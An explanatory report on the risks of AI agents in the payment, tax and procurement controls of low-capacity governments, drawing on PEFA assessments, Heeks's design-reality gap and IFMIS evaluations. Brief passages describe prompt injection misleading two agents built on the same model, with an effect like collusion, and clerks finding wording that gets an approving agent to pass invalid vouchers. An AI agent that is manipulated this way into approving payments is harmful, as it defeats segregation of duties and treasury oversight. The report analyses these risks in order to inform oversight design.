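# Risks of deploying AI agents in the financial systems of low-capacity states

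## How public money moves, and where an AI agent could act

Public financial management (PFM) is the set of rules and routines by which a government budgets, collects, spends, records and audits money. Most governments now do much of this work in software, and some of their advisers would like artificial intelligence (AI) to take over part of it. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, for instance by opening files or issuing payments. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) technical note *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management*, Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues (2026) imagine finance ministries in which AI agents check budget data, produce reports and handle approvals, "eliminating redundant layers of review".

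A review that looks redundant in a well-staffed treasury may be the only check a payment gets in a weak one. Judging what an agent could put at risk there requires knowing the purpose of each layer of review.

### One supplier payment, step by step

Suppose a health ministry buys twenty vaccine refrigerators for its rural clinics. The titles of the officers involved vary by country, but the steps happen in nearly the same order. The IMF's *Guidelines for Public Expenditure Management* describes six stages, from authorisation to accounting, in Commonwealth, francophone, Latin American and post-communist administrations.

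Parliament first appropriates the money by approving a budget line. The ministry may spend up to that amount, normally within the year, and this legal ceiling is the protection at this stage. In some Commonwealth countries, the finance ministry adds a tighter limit by releasing the money monthly or quarterly.

The next stage is commitment, when the ministry signs a contract or purchase order and can expect a bill. Before anyone signs, an officer should confirm that the budget line has enough money left and that cash will be available when the bill is due. Without this check, unpaid bills build up as arrears, so Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA), an international programme for assessing government finances, rates it separately in *Dimension 25.2. Effectiveness of expenditure commitment controls*. In Francophone systems, a finance ministry controller approves each commitment.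 In many other systems, no central office kept a record of commitments when the IMF wrote its guidelines.

When the refrigerators arrive, somebody counts them, compares them with the order and signs. Vanuatu's Department of Finance and Treasury, in *Benchmarking Procedures*, requires that this person not be the officer who approved the spending. Nobody can verify the count from the files alone. If a storekeeper signs for twenty refrigerators when only twelve came, every later officer works from a false record, and so would any software.

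The supplier then sends an invoice, and an accounts clerk prepares a payment voucher, the internal form used to request payment from the treasury. It lists the sum, the payee and the budget line. Under the Government of Papua New Guinea's *Payment Processing* (2026), a claims examiner confirms that the supplier is on the register and that the goods have arrived, then scans the invoice and enters it in the system.

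The vendor master file is the register of approved suppliers and their bank details. Anyone who can alter it can redirect a payment without touching the voucher. The goods, invoice and signatures can all be genuine while the money goes to someone else's account. Kiribati therefore requires approval for each change of bank account, and its Ministry of Finance, in *How to change Vendor Bank Account* (2025), tells staff to attach a document that reviewers can use to check the new details. In Canada, a high-capacity comparison, the Government of Nova Scotia's *Vendor Master File Policy and Procedures* requires a void cheque or a form with the bank's stamp, and staff return any request without the required documents.

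Payments need several approvals. In Papua New Guinea, a financial delegate confirms that funds are available and approves invoices up to a personal limit. Above that limit, the file goes to a "Section 32 officer", named after a section of the finance law, who makes the spending decision. A certifying officer checks the claim against the rules, and an authorising officer checks that the certificate is there and releases the payment.

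The treasury makes the payment by instructing the bank, either by cheque or by electronic transfer. Papua New Guinea is moving from cheques to electronic transfer, and the PNG Department of Finance's *Financial Instructions* include a timetable of August 2026 for the move. This changes the control as well as the speed, because two user accounts now have to release a transfer where two officers once had to sign a cheque. The protection therefore depends on who holds which password.

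Afterwards an officer does a bank reconciliation, comparing the government's cash book with the bank statement. This exposes payments the bank made that nobody recorded, or cheques that cleared for more than the book shows. The Government of PNG's *Designing Internal Controls* (2026) reserves the task for someone who neither handles money nor processes spending. Last, internal auditors test the controls from inside the administration, and an external auditor reports to parliament. Papua New Guinea's internal auditors may advise on the design of a control but may not operate one, and for twelve months they may not audit an area they helped design. By the same logic, a government should not let one AI system both run a control and test it.

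### The controls behind the steps

Throughout the process, no one person may request, approve, pay and record the same transaction, so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. Accountants call this segregation of duties. PEFA's *Dimension 25.1. Segregation of duties* lists four responsibilities to keep apart: authorisation, recording, custody of assets, and reconciliation or audit.

The Government of PNG acknowledges that the rule fails when officers collude, but adds that frequent reconciliation and internal audit can still catch them. The rule also fails when a senior manager overrides it, and an office with two clerks cannot fill five roles. The government's manual separates system weaknesses, where a control is missing, from operational weaknesses, where the control exists but the responsible officer does not carry it out. New software can fix system weaknesses more easily than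 operational ones.

Most of these checks now run through an integrated financial management information system (IFMIS), the software in which a government records its budget, commitments, payments and accounts. A working IFMIS can block a commitment that exceeds the budget line, pass a voucher from one officer to the next, and keep an audit trail of who did what to a transaction and when. *Fraud and corruption risks in poor supplier management*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, lists the lack of an audit trail for changes to supplier records among the main risks. In the World Bank survey that Pattanayak and colleagues use, 193 governments report having an IFMIS, but the survey relies on self-reporting and does not test the quality of the systems. Incomplete and inconsistent data remain common. Governments also spend some money outside the IFMIS, and this off-system spending bypasses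 all of its checks.

### Tax and procurement

With tax, money flows the other way, from people and firms to the state. A person or firm registers for a taxpayer number, and the tax office checks the register against other records, such as company registrations. The taxpayer files a return, which officials can compare with customs data or trading partners' invoices. No office can examine every return, so officials select a few for audit, ideally by criteria that the inspector cannot manipulate. An officer then makes an assessment, the formal decision on what the taxpayer owes, and a second officer should review it. If the taxpayer has overpaid, the state owes a refund, which is as exposed to false claims and altered bank details as any other payment. A taxpayer who disagrees may appeal to a different official or a tribunal.

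A wrong supplier payment costs the treasury money, while a wrong tax assessment falls on a citizen or shopkeeper, who has to notice it, understand it and contest it. An appeal works only if the tax office can explain the assessment, which is harder when a statistical model produced it.

Procurement comes before the commitment. Officials write a specification of what they need, publish a tender, evaluate the bids, award the contract and take delivery. From there, the process is the same as for the supplier payment above. Under PEFA, the staff who prepare the tender should not evaluate the bids, and the person who signs the contract should not record it. Each step can be manipulated in a different way. A specification can be written to fit one firm's product, a tender can close before rivals hear of it, and an evaluator can mark down a cheaper bid on quality.

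Spending thresholds create another risk, because officials can avoid them by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. The Government of PNG's *Procurement* (2025) requires every purchase above a department head's own authority limit to appear in a procurement plan, so splitting a purchase can keep it out of the plan. The Government of PNG's *Test Program Guides* (2026) for auditors lists "procurement splitting" as a risk, along with excessive access rights in the payment system.

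### Scoring, drafting, acting

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five classes. Hand-coded systems follow rules written by a programmer, as a finance ministry's IFMIS does when it blocks an overspend. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, and experts can still inspect those rules. Black-box systems also learn rules from data, but even experts cannot usefully read them. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are trained by an outside company for no particular task. Agentic systems add the ability to act over time.

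Three uses of AI matter most for the refrigerator purchase. A model that scores transactions, whether glass-box or black-box, might give the invoice 87 out of 100 because the supplier registered last week. That is a red flag, a pattern in data that suggests fraud but does not prove it, and someone has to decide what to do about it. A language model might draft the voucher or a letter to the supplier, which has no effect until an officer uses it. An agent could open the invoice, look up the purchase order, find a mismatch, email the clinic, read the reply, correct the voucher and submit it. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that using agents changes what oversight has to do. Officials can check scores and drafts one at a time, but they need to monitor an agent while it runs and be able to stop it.

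What the system is allowed to do matters as much as what kind of system it is. There are four levels of authority: read, draft, approve and execute.

A system with read-only access can check the invoice, the contract and the vendor master file and report what looks wrong. It cannot move money, but it can still miss a fraud, wrongly report an honest supplier or lead officers to ignore whatever it did not flag.

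An AI agent with authority to draft fills in the voucher, and an officer submits it. This check works only if the officer reads the voucher. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias, and an officer with two hundred vouchers to process has a strong incentive to do so.

An agent with authority to approve payments takes the place of the financial delegate or certifying officer, and its decision sends the file onward. An agent with authority to execute payments can instruct the bank. Once it has done so, recovering a mistaken transfer depends on the bank and the recipient.

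These levels are harder to separate in practice, because they apply to individual records as well as to the whole system. An agent that can only draft vouchers but can also edit the vendor master file effectively has power over payments. If it changes a vendor's account number, a human who later approves a correct voucher will send the money to the wrong account. A ministry that gives one agent the passwords of the examiner, the delegate and the certifying officer also removes the segregation of duties, even though the audit trail will show three users. Using two agents with separate accounts may not restore it if both run on the same language model, since the same forged delivery note or prompt injection (text inside a document that an AI system takes for an instruction) could mislead both, with an effect similar to collusion.

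### What low capacity means, and how assessors measure it

A low-capacity state is one whose administration often cannot carry out its own rules because it lacks staff, records, equipment or enforcement. This differs from corruption, the abuse of office for private gain, which can flourish even in an administration with excellent records. A clerk who pays an invoice twice because the first voucher went missing has stolen nothing, and an AI agent that never loses a voucher would help prevent this mistake. The agent would do little to stop a senior official from ordering payment for goods that never arrived, and if it took instructions from that official's account, it would carry out the order faster.

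Corruption, poverty and financial management are also measured differently. The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks 182 countries and territories by perceived public-sector corruption (Transparency International Zambia, *2025 CPI Zambia Highlights Report*, 2026). It does not measure whether a treasury can reconcile its accounts. Poverty rates measure what people have to live on. *Malawi Governance and Public Finance Systems* (Fjeldstad, Orre and Sahgal, 2025) puts 66 per cent of Malawi's population below a line of three dollars a day. It rates the country's financial management and anti-corruption separately, both at C on a scale from A to D. The obstacles it found were weak expenditure control and arrears in financial management, and political interference in high-level investigations in anti-corruption.

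The three tend to occur together. The standard measure of capacity in public finance is the PEFA assessment, which covers 94 characteristics under 31 indicators, from budget reliability to external audit (PEFA 2025). Assessors grade each from D to A, and analysts convert the letters into numbers from 1 to 4, where 2 marks basic performance. The IMF's *Is PFM Performance Still Improving* (2026) reports an average of 2.1 for low-income countries and 2.3 for lower-middle-income ones. Countries in Europe and Central Asia score above the average in most income groups, so income alone does not determine capacity. PEFA advises against relying on averages, because a country may be good at budgeting but poor at auditing.

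The Gambia illustrates the unevenness. Its Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs, in the *Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA) Roadmap 2024* (2025), published these grades among others:

| Area | Grade | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | D | Open tendering for under 10 per cent of contracts |
| Controls on non-salary spending | D+ | Clear rules but poor compliance, including on segregation of duties |
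| Accounting for revenue | D+ | No complete reconciliation of tax assessments, collections, arrears and transfers |
| Internal audit | D or D+ (the roadmap gives both) | Managers responded to 9 per cent of findings in 2021 |
| External audit | D+ | At most 60 per cent of expenditure covered, with long delays |
| Financial data integrity | C+ | Access limits and audit trails in the IFMIS, but inefficient bank reconciliation |

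The best grade in the table is for a largely automated area. Around that software, PEFA's *The Gambia 2024* (2024) found "widespread and routine violations of internal control rules", along with donor projects and agencies whose money never enters the IFMIS. An agent inside the Gambian system would therefore see orderly records of an incomplete set of transactions. The evidence dates from November 2022, and officials supplied some of it late or not at all, which is itself a symptom of the weaknesses being assessed.

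PEFA scores also depend on how strictly assessors apply the framework. Zambia's scores fell on many indicators between its last two assessments, and PEFA's *Zambia 2025* (2025) attributes part of the fall to differences in strictness. The findings behind the scores are easier to interpret. Zambia's auditor general covers every central government entity, but many audit recommendations are not acted on. Open competition accounts for less than half of procurement.

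Few published accounts describe an AI agent paying suppliers or assessing tax in a country like these, so the risks have to be inferred from other evidence. Research on failed government software explains how a design can clash with the office that receives it, which the information-systems scholar Richard Heeks calls the design-reality gap. Evaluations of the IFMIS show how officials used earlier tools, and forensic audits show how thieves got round them. Field experiments can isolate the effect of a digital reform, but the reform need not have involved an agent. Laboratory tests involve agents, but with clean files and no corrupt superior, and the AI now used in treasuries mostly produces scores or drafts. Applying findings from one of these settings to another can lead to errors. Of 91 influential papers on AI in government that Rystrøm and colleagues examined, 41 per cent drew conclusions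 broader than the system they had studied could support.

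## Why government systems fail: the gap between design and local conditions

Governments in poor countries were buying computers for their treasuries and tax offices long before AI agents were available, and most of the projects disappointed at least some of the people involved. The usual explanation is Richard Heeks's design-reality gap. Designers make assumptions about the office that will use a system, and the more those assumptions differ from how the office works, the more likely the project is to fail. Heeks sketched an early version of the idea in *Information Technology, Government and Development* (1998) and developed it in papers published in 2002 and 2003.

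### How often projects fail

Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, sorts projects by three outcomes. One is total failure, in which the government never uses the system or abandons it immediately. For example, a municipality in Southern Africa introduced a land licensing system that nobody used, largely because powerful groups were profiting from the existing way of issuing licences.

A system partially fails when it misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. Heeks includes systems that work at first and then lapse, such as the touch-screen kiosks that South Africa's government put in remote communities of North-West Province. People liked them, but the content became outdated and the kiosks were gone in less than a year. He also includes systems that please one group at the expense of another. Most finance managers at Ghana's Volta River Authority welcomed a new accounts and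 personnel system, but some junior staff resented it and older workers in particular avoided it.

A government system succeeds when it meets the main goals of most groups involved without significant harm. In Mauritius, for example, several hundred large firms could report their income and value-added taxes through one channel. Software split each report among the departments concerned and ordered the transfer of funds, which reduced errors and arrears.

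Heeks's much-quoted estimate for developing countries is that 35 per cent of e-government projects are total failures, 50 per cent are partial failures and 15 per cent are successes. He acknowledged that the evidence was weak and that even aid donors rarely seemed to produce evaluations. In 1998 he had offered what a workshop report called a "guesstimate" that up to 80 per cent of public-sector IT fails in some way. His own survey of eleven African projects found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. Total failures were therefore 18 per cent of that sample, about half the share in his wider estimate. The partial-failure category is also broad, since it includes useful systems that missed one major goal.

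Later authors have mostly repeated the numbers. The book chapter *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes all three percentages. Masiero also quotes them in *The Origins of Failure*, but notes the lack of newer data and thinks that unfinished and unused projects have become rarer as people have grown used to phones and the internet. The estimate therefore supports the claim that failure was common around 2000, but a finance ministry cannot use it to judge how likely a payment agent is to fail today.

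### Seven dimensions and a score out of 70

Governments buy systems to change how an office works, so every useful project creates a gap between the system's design and the office's current conditions. Heeks describes a trade-off in which more ambitious designs promise larger benefits but carry more risk. He cites a World Bank survey in which ambitious or complex African projects were the most likely to fail. The trade-off is harder for poor states, because the money and skilled staff that a failed project uses up are harder to replace.

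Heeks breaks the gap into seven dimensions. Information covers the records an office keeps and how they move between people. Technology covers equipment, software, and the networks and electricity they need. Processes are the steps staff actually follow, whether or not they match the manual. Objectives and values, which Heeks considers the key dimension, include what the people involved want, openly or privately, and the culture and politics around them. Staffing and skills covers the number of staff and their abilities. Management systems and structures are the hierarchy, supervision and rules. Other resources are mainly time and money.

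An assessor gives each dimension a number from 0 to 10. A 0 means that the office could use the system without changing anything, a 5 that it would have to change to some degree, and a 10 that it would have to change completely. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), Heeks adds the seven numbers and attaches an outcome to each range of totals:

| Total | Expected outcome if nobody acts to close the gaps |
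|---|---|
| 57–70 | The project will almost certainly fail |
| 43–56 | It may well fail |
| 29–42 | It might fail totally, and might well fail partially |
| 15–28 | It might fail partially |
| 0–14 | It may well succeed |

Adding the scores gives all seven dimensions the same weight, even though Heeks considers objectives and values the most important. A licensing system that powerful people refuse to use could score 10 on that dimension and 0 on the other six, and its total of 10 would put it in the safest band.

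### Where Heeks expects the widest gaps

Heeks names three situations that tend to produce large gaps. One, which he calls a hard-soft gap, arises when designers build a rational system for a political organisation. An East African ministry of fisheries acquired a scientific information system to support its strategic decisions. The designers assumed that officials decided by weighing formal evidence within clear structures. The officials instead relied on informal information and gut feeling, and their decisions followed personal and political interests, so they ignored the information the system produced. A payment agent might be ignored in the same way in a treasury that is short of cash. If it queues vouchers by due date while senior officials decide by telephone which suppliers to pay, staff will soon learn to bypass it.

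A gap can also arise when a government office adopts software designed for the private sector. Company accounting software can treat an approved invoice as a bill to pay, but a ministry's invoice must also clear budget and cash checks before payment. An agent tuned for corporate accounts departments would have to learn these checks, some of which may exist only in circulars.

The remaining situation arises when poor countries use systems designed in rich ones. Ghana's customs service automated its data with a system from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body in Geneva, and help from Ghanaians who had studied in the West. According to research Heeks cites, the designers had assumed a culture of compliance that did not exist in Ghana. Only a "tiny minority" of departments used the system, and tax evasion and fraud continued. The case dates from the 1990s, and the evidence comes mainly from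 one researcher's account.

The distance between where a system is designed and where it is used matters, as does the difference in wealth. Heeks (2003), in *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, warns that a system made for New Delhi is unlikely to suit Johannesburg. He also concedes that his contrasts between African and Western administration, such as the greater weight African administrations give to kinship and patronage, are stereotypes with many exceptions. A ministry would do better to describe how its own office works than to rely on these contrasts.

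The gap between design and local conditions can be small even in a large organisation. Johannesburg's metropolitan council built an intranet cheaply and in stages, mostly on equipment it already had. The intranet gave users the information they wanted and served the political ambitions of senior councillors. It succeeded, and the council later extended it to community leaders.

### Two designs for one voucher office

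Suppose the treasury that handles the health ministry's refrigerator purchase is considering two AI projects. Design A is an agent that reads scanned papers and approves payment vouchers. Design B is a read-only tool that compares vouchers with the ledger and gives a clerk a list of mismatches. The ratings below are for an imagined office and illustrate how the method works.

| Dimension | Design A: agent approves vouchers | Design B: tool lists mismatches |
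|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 4 |
| Technology | 6 | 3 |
| Processes | 7 | 2 |
| Objectives and values | 6 | 3 |
| Staffing and skills | 8 | 4 |
| Management systems and structures | 7 | 3 |
| Other resources | 6 | 3 |
| Total out of 70 | 48 | 22 |

Design A gets an 8 for information because the agent needs complete, legible and truthful papers for each purchase, and in this office delivery notes go missing or arrive months late in handwriting. An agent that read the papers better would close only part of the gap, since a legible delivery note can still be false. The rating would fall if clinics recorded deliveries by phone on the day and suppliers sent invoices in a standard electronic form. Design B gets a 4 because it uses vouchers and ledger entries that the treasury already has, and a missing record appears on the list as a mismatch. That rating would rise if the ledger ran three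 months behind. Neither design would detect off-system spending.

The agent scores 6 on technology because it needs working scanners, a reliable connection to its language model, and permission to change records in the IFMIS. Spare scanners and a paper process for power cuts would lower the score. The mismatch tool scores 3 because it can run once a week on a file exported from the ledger and can wait until the power returns. Its score would rise if staff had to call the software supplier to export the file.

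The widest gap is in processes. Design A removes an officer's judgement from the chain, along with informal steps that may have been useful, such as calling the clinic to ask whether the goods came. This gap scores 7, though limiting the agent to small recurring bills, such as electricity, would lower the score. Under Design B, the clerk still reconciles records but starts from a list, so the gap scores 2. In an office that has stopped reconciling records, Design B introduces a new job, and the gap scores about 6.

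Ratings for objectives and values depend on who gains from the present arrangement. A minister tired of complaints from unpaid suppliers may want Design A, but it takes discretion away from certifying officers, some of whom use that discretion to protect clinics and others to collect bribes. Design A is rated 6 because of these mixed interests. The rating could rise to 9 where senior people profit from deciding who gets paid, and fall where the treasury publishes its payment queue and officials have already lost that power. Design B is rated 3 because clerks still decide what to do about each mismatch, so it threatens them less. Its rating would rise if the list of mismatches went straight to the auditor general, but the tool would also become more useful.

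Design A also needs people who can test the agent, notice when its approvals drift, investigate unusual cases and switch it off. Few low-capacity treasuries employ such people, so staffing and skills scores an 8. A monitoring team shared by several ministries could lower that score. Design B's clerk needs some training and enough time, so a 4 seems fair, but the clerk would need far more of both if the tool produced hundreds of false mismatches a week.

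Management systems and structures include the law. Financial regulations usually name the officer who certifies a payment. Under Design A no officer issues the certificate, but somebody must still answer for it. The records also need protection. At a workshop reported by Heeks, the archivist Piers Cain warned that computer records are easier to alter than paper and less durable. Design A's score of 7 would fall if the government amended its regulations to name a responsible officer and had an independent unit keep the agent's logs. Design B needs only a supervisor who asks each month what happened to the mismatches. Its score of 3 would double in an office where supervisors never ask.

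Design A scores 6 for other resources because of the cost of connecting the agent to the IFMIS and maintaining it after the donor has left. Heeks doubted that automation saved African governments money, because public-sector wages were at most a tenth of Western levels while computing cost two to three times as much as in the West. Those figures are more than twenty years old, and a treasury would have to redo the calculation for software it pays for by use. A budget line covering several years would lower Design A's rating. Design B costs less and scores 3, but its rating would rise if the tool depended on a consultant's annual visit.

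On Heeks's scale, Design A's score of 48 means it "may well fail", and Design B's score of 22 means it "might" fail partially. Limiting the agent to electricity bills and collecting those bills electronically might cut Design A's rating for processes from 7 to 4 and for information from 8 to 5. Its total would then be 42, one band lower. But the bands are only about fourteen points wide. Two honest assessors could put Design A in different bands if one rated every dimension a point higher, because their totals would differ by seven. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs in the same office, rated by the same assessor, than for predicting whether a design will fail.

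Design B scores lower, but it will not speed up payments to suppliers, and a busy clerk can ignore the list.

### Why failed reforms repeat themselves

Heeks explains why individual projects fail, while Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, in *Building State Capability* (2017), ask why some states go through repeated reforms without getting much better at the work of government. They call this a capability trap.

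The gap starts with what development researchers call isomorphic mimicry. Just as a harmless snake can survive by looking like a venomous one, a ministry can win money and approval by passing the law, opening the agency or buying the software that a well-run state has. Outsiders can check within days whether a procurement law exists, but need years to find out whether anyone obeys it. Officials therefore have good reason to copy the appearance, and the few who improve the actual work get little credit.

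Governments then give the new institution its full workload at once, which Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call premature load bearing. Staff who cannot follow all the new procedures under pressure bypass them and fill in the forms afterwards. Actual practice moves away from the official procedure, everybody learns that the rules are for show, and the next reform adds more rules.

An AI agent suits this kind of mimicry because it makes a treasury look modern to its lenders, and officials can easily show a visiting delegation a screen of approved vouchers. Appearance and practice can differ widely even without AI. The Gambia's PEFA grades, for example, show orderly financial software alongside routine violations of the controls around it.

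AI agents could either reduce or increase the workload of treasury staff. An agent that checks the arithmetic on ten thousand vouchers frees clerks to do other work, such as visiting clinics to count refrigerators. This is probably the best case for using agents in a weak treasury. But staff would still have to handle the incomplete, disputed and suspicious vouchers that an agent cannot, and they would no longer have the easy ones they used to learn on. Whether the workload falls or rises depends on how many hard cases there are and who is available to deal with them, however accurate the agent is on the easy ones.

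Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend that governments start from a problem of their own, try small solutions and adjust them as they learn. Design B comes closer to this than Design A, since a clerk who investigates mismatches finds out where the records go wrong. The three researchers rely largely on cross-country indicators and case histories. These can establish that rules and practice diverge, but they are weaker evidence that mimicry is the cause, because a government that sincerely tries to adopt a good system and fails looks much the same from outside as one that only imitates it.

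### Does the score predict failure?

A proper test of whether the gap between design and local conditions predicts failure would have assessors rate many projects before launch and compare the ratings with the outcomes some years later. Most published studies instead assess projects after their outcomes are known, and an assessor who knows that a project collapsed will find it easy to see a large gap. Heeks derived the seven dimensions from African projects whose outcomes he already knew, then tried the model on six case studies from Asia, Southern Africa and the Middle East.

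Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, reviewed 64 studies and sorted 181 root causes of failure under the seven dimensions. Every cause fit, which is unsurprising because the dimensions cover data, machines, people, rules, motives and money. The more practical finding is that poor specification of what the system had to do accounted for the most root causes, 22, ahead of poor project management with 19. Tanzania's National Health Insurance Fund, for instance, accepted a claims system that lacked critical features. Staff had to do essential steps by hand, including moving data between parts of the system, and claims were slow and prone to error. An AI agent that a treasury gets from a vendor could have similar gaps.

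Lessa, Negash and Belachew (2012), in *Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation*, studied an Ethiopian project because it had succeeded. They still found higher gaps on five of the seven dimensions, including objectives and values, and lower gaps only on processes and on management systems and structures. "Higher" may mean only higher than on the other two dimensions, so the case does not refute Heeks, but it does suggest that a project can succeed despite several sizeable gaps.

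The same three researchers, Lessa, Negash and Belachew, came closer to a forecast in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, which rated a land information system in one Ethiopian city while the project was still under way. Staff could already find land records faster and more simply, but the city had put only part of the system in place, and public servants sometimes circumvented it for personal gain. Using data from four groups with a stake in the project, the researchers found the more serious gaps in management systems and structures, staffing, and objectives and values, and smaller ones in some parts of the system itself. They then drew up an action plan while the city could still use it.

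The model is useful here as a checklist in the middle of a project. The case is a weak test of its predictions, because the researchers could already see that the project had partly failed, and a plan alone cannot show that closing the gaps would have rescued it. The Ethiopian ratings are a reason to examine the office that would use a payment agent at least as closely as the software.

The ratings also depend on whom the assessor asks. One of the study questions accompanying Heeks's *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* is whose design and whose reality the gap involves. At the Volta River Authority, finance managers and junior staff would have given very different answers about the same system. In the voucher office, the vendor, donor, treasurer, clerk and unpaid supplier all have a view, and averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement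 that makes the project fail.

Corruption makes the gap between design and local conditions harder to manage. For an official who takes a share of inflated invoices, an honest agent would score 10, the widest gap, on objectives and values. Heeks generally advises adapting designs to local reality, but a design adapted to theft no longer works as a control. A government that wants to prevent fraud has to keep this gap open and find the authority to do so. The score can help predict resistance, but deciding whether to make concessions takes judgement about the people involved.

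De (2005), in *Assessment of e-government projects*, raises a related objection based on large projects in India. He finds gap analysis useful but "inadequate" for the complexity of such systems, and would also analyze second-order effects and the groups on both the supply and demand sides.

Gaps also change once people start using a system. Heeks argues that local staff can reduce them by improvising, and with most software this is welcome. In payment systems, however, improvising can disable a control. For example, two officers might share a password so that salaries go out while one is travelling. With Design A, clerks might discover which wording gets a voucher approved and use it on every voucher, valid or not. The agent would then appear to fit the office better each month, and a treasury would notice the problem only by comparing approved vouchers with actual deliveries.

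Masiero argues that a system can fit its users and still fail. She interviewed 126 people about the computerisation of subsidised food rations in the Indian state of Kerala, where a critical mass of users adopted the new ration card system but the project still missed its objectives. She borrows the term "expectation failure" for such cases. She criticises Heeks's model for classifying gaps without explaining why designers leave them there. An AI agent with authority to approve payments could fail in the same way as the ration card system. Every officer might use it and every voucher might pass through it, while the treasury still pays for twenty refrigerators when twelve have arrived.

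## What happened when governments installed financial management systems

An AI agent that checks or pays vouchers would take most of its facts from the government's integrated financial management information system (IFMIS), such as how much a budget line has left and whether the treasury has already paid an invoice. Governments in poor countries have been installing these systems since the 1980s, often with money from the World Bank and other donors, who have evaluated many of the projects. The evaluations give some idea of how far an agent could rely on the systems' records.

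### Long projects with thin plans

By July 2026 the World Bank had financed 171 projects involving financial management systems in 87 countries. The projects cost about $6.5 billion including the borrowers' share, of which about $1.3 billion went on the systems themselves, according to the World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)*. *Financial Management Information Systems*, a 2011 World Bank study by Dener, Watkins and Dorotinsky, reviewed the 87 projects in 51 countries that the Bank had financed by then, of which 55 were complete and 32 still running.

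A comprehensive World Bank project took almost eight years on average, including 16 months of preparation, according to PEM-PAL's *Treasury Community of Practice Workshop* (2011), the minutes of a meeting where treasury officials from Europe and Central Asia discussed the study. Extensions were common, mostly because the Bank and the borrower restructured the project or because buying equipment and software took longer than planned. An Asian Development Bank project planned for four years was still unfinished after ten, and the bank's own evaluation, *Fiscal Management Efficiency Project*, describes the original timeline as over-optimistic.

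Costs look better, with the 55 completed projects costing $1,399 million against an estimate of $1,363 million, an overrun of 3 per cent by the World Bank's count. But a project can stay within its budget by delivering less. The scope and ambition of the World Bank's project in Iraq were reduced in May 2021 and again in January 2024, according to the *Implementation Completion Report (ICR) Review* by the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's evaluation arm, which reports to its board.

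Most projects began without documents specifying what to build. The World Bank's 2011 study found that, during preparation, 41 of the 55 completed projects had no strategy for reforming public finance, 47 had no conceptual design and 51 had no system design. Only four projects had a system design, too few to compare with the other 51 to see whether lacking one caused the delays.

It is harder to establish whether the systems lasted. The World Bank rated its own performance and the borrower's as satisfactory or better in 61 per cent of projects, but those ratings cover how the two ran the project, not whether the system was still working five years later. The World Bank's researchers suggested that future studies ask the client governments that question. A project's rating can also differ from the condition of the system it leaves behind. The World Bank's *Gambia* (2021) rates the outcome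 of The Gambia's IFMIS project as moderately unsatisfactory, yet PEFA's assessors later graded the country's financial data above the spending controls around it.

The Bank often lacked the means to track its projects' effects. Hashim and Piatti (2016) report in *A Diagnostic Framework* that, of the closed projects with a monitoring rating, 77 per cent had monitoring frameworks rated modest or negligible. Ghana and Malawi did not budget for maintenance, and their systems deteriorated at some cost, according to Stewart, Kahn and Long (2026) in *Better software options for public financial management*, a paper from the research institute ODI Global.

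### How a good system can control little money

Hashim and Piatti-Fünfkirchen (2018) argue in *Lessons from reforming financial management information systems* that a system improves budget management only if the government meets three conditions. First, it has to diagnose its problems, including gaps in the law and in the payment process, before it buys anything. Otherwise, as the same researchers write in *What We Can Learn from Tolstoy about FMIS*, it may end up with software in which "the wrong things are done faster". Second, it has to manage the system's whole life cycle, from design and procurement through gradual installation to a maintenance budget. Third, it has to send its spending through the system and use the system's controls.

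The Independent Evaluation Group's *Reforming Financial Management Information Systems* draws on field evaluations in Cambodia, Ghana, Malawi, Vietnam and Zambia, earlier research and the World Bank's project files. It acknowledges that the evidence of cause and effect is thin and that five countries cannot represent all the others. The argument about coverage does not depend on the sample, however, because software cannot stop a payment that never enters it.

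In 2016, Hashim and Piatti scored 22 countries on coverage, meaning how much government spending went through the financial management system. A country with a working system started with 25 points and lost points for each kind of spending that bypassed it, such as capital projects, donor money, debt service, or fees that agencies collect and keep. A payment counted as covered only if the system checked it against the budget before paying it. The researchers also scored the system's core functions, such as budget checks and payment controls, along with its technology and the treasury single account, which keeps the government's cash together at the central bank, where the treasury can see and use it.

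| Country | Treasury single account (of 10) | Coverage (of 25) | Core functions (of 40) | Technology (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 2 | 9 | 34 | 9 |
| Cambodia | 5 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| Malawi | 7 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Zambia | 3 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| Pakistan | 7 | 15 | 26 | 9 |
| Vietnam | 7 | 23 | 34 | 8 |
| Afghanistan | 8 | 25 | 22 | 8 |

Ghana and Vietnam had equally capable software, but Vietnam's covered a far larger share of government spending. Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the sample, got full marks for coverage with a system that scored only 22 for functionality. Coverage therefore seems to depend more on who has to use the system than on how good the software is. Hashim and Piatti advised governments with low coverage to close the gaps instead of buying more technology, which Zambia and Malawi were planning to do. The same advice would apply to a treasury considering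 an AI agent.

These points do not measure shares of spending, so Ghana's 9 out of 25 does not mean that 36 per cent of its money passed through the system. Finance officials and World Bank staff supplied the data, and the scores are now ten years old. Countries with higher total scores also tended to have better PEFA grades, but a well-run treasury might earn both for reasons unrelated to software.

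In many countries, fewer than 10 per cent of transactions make up more than 85 per cent of spending, and more than half make up only 1 or 2 per cent, according to *Ensuring Better PFM Outcomes from Countries' FMIS* (Piatti-Fünfkirchen, Hashim and Farooq, 2020). Bringing a few large payments into a financial management system therefore matters more than bringing in many small ones. Payroll and civil service pensions probably account for 30 to 40 per cent of a budget, according to the World Bank's *Investing in financial management information systems for better public financial management outcomes*.

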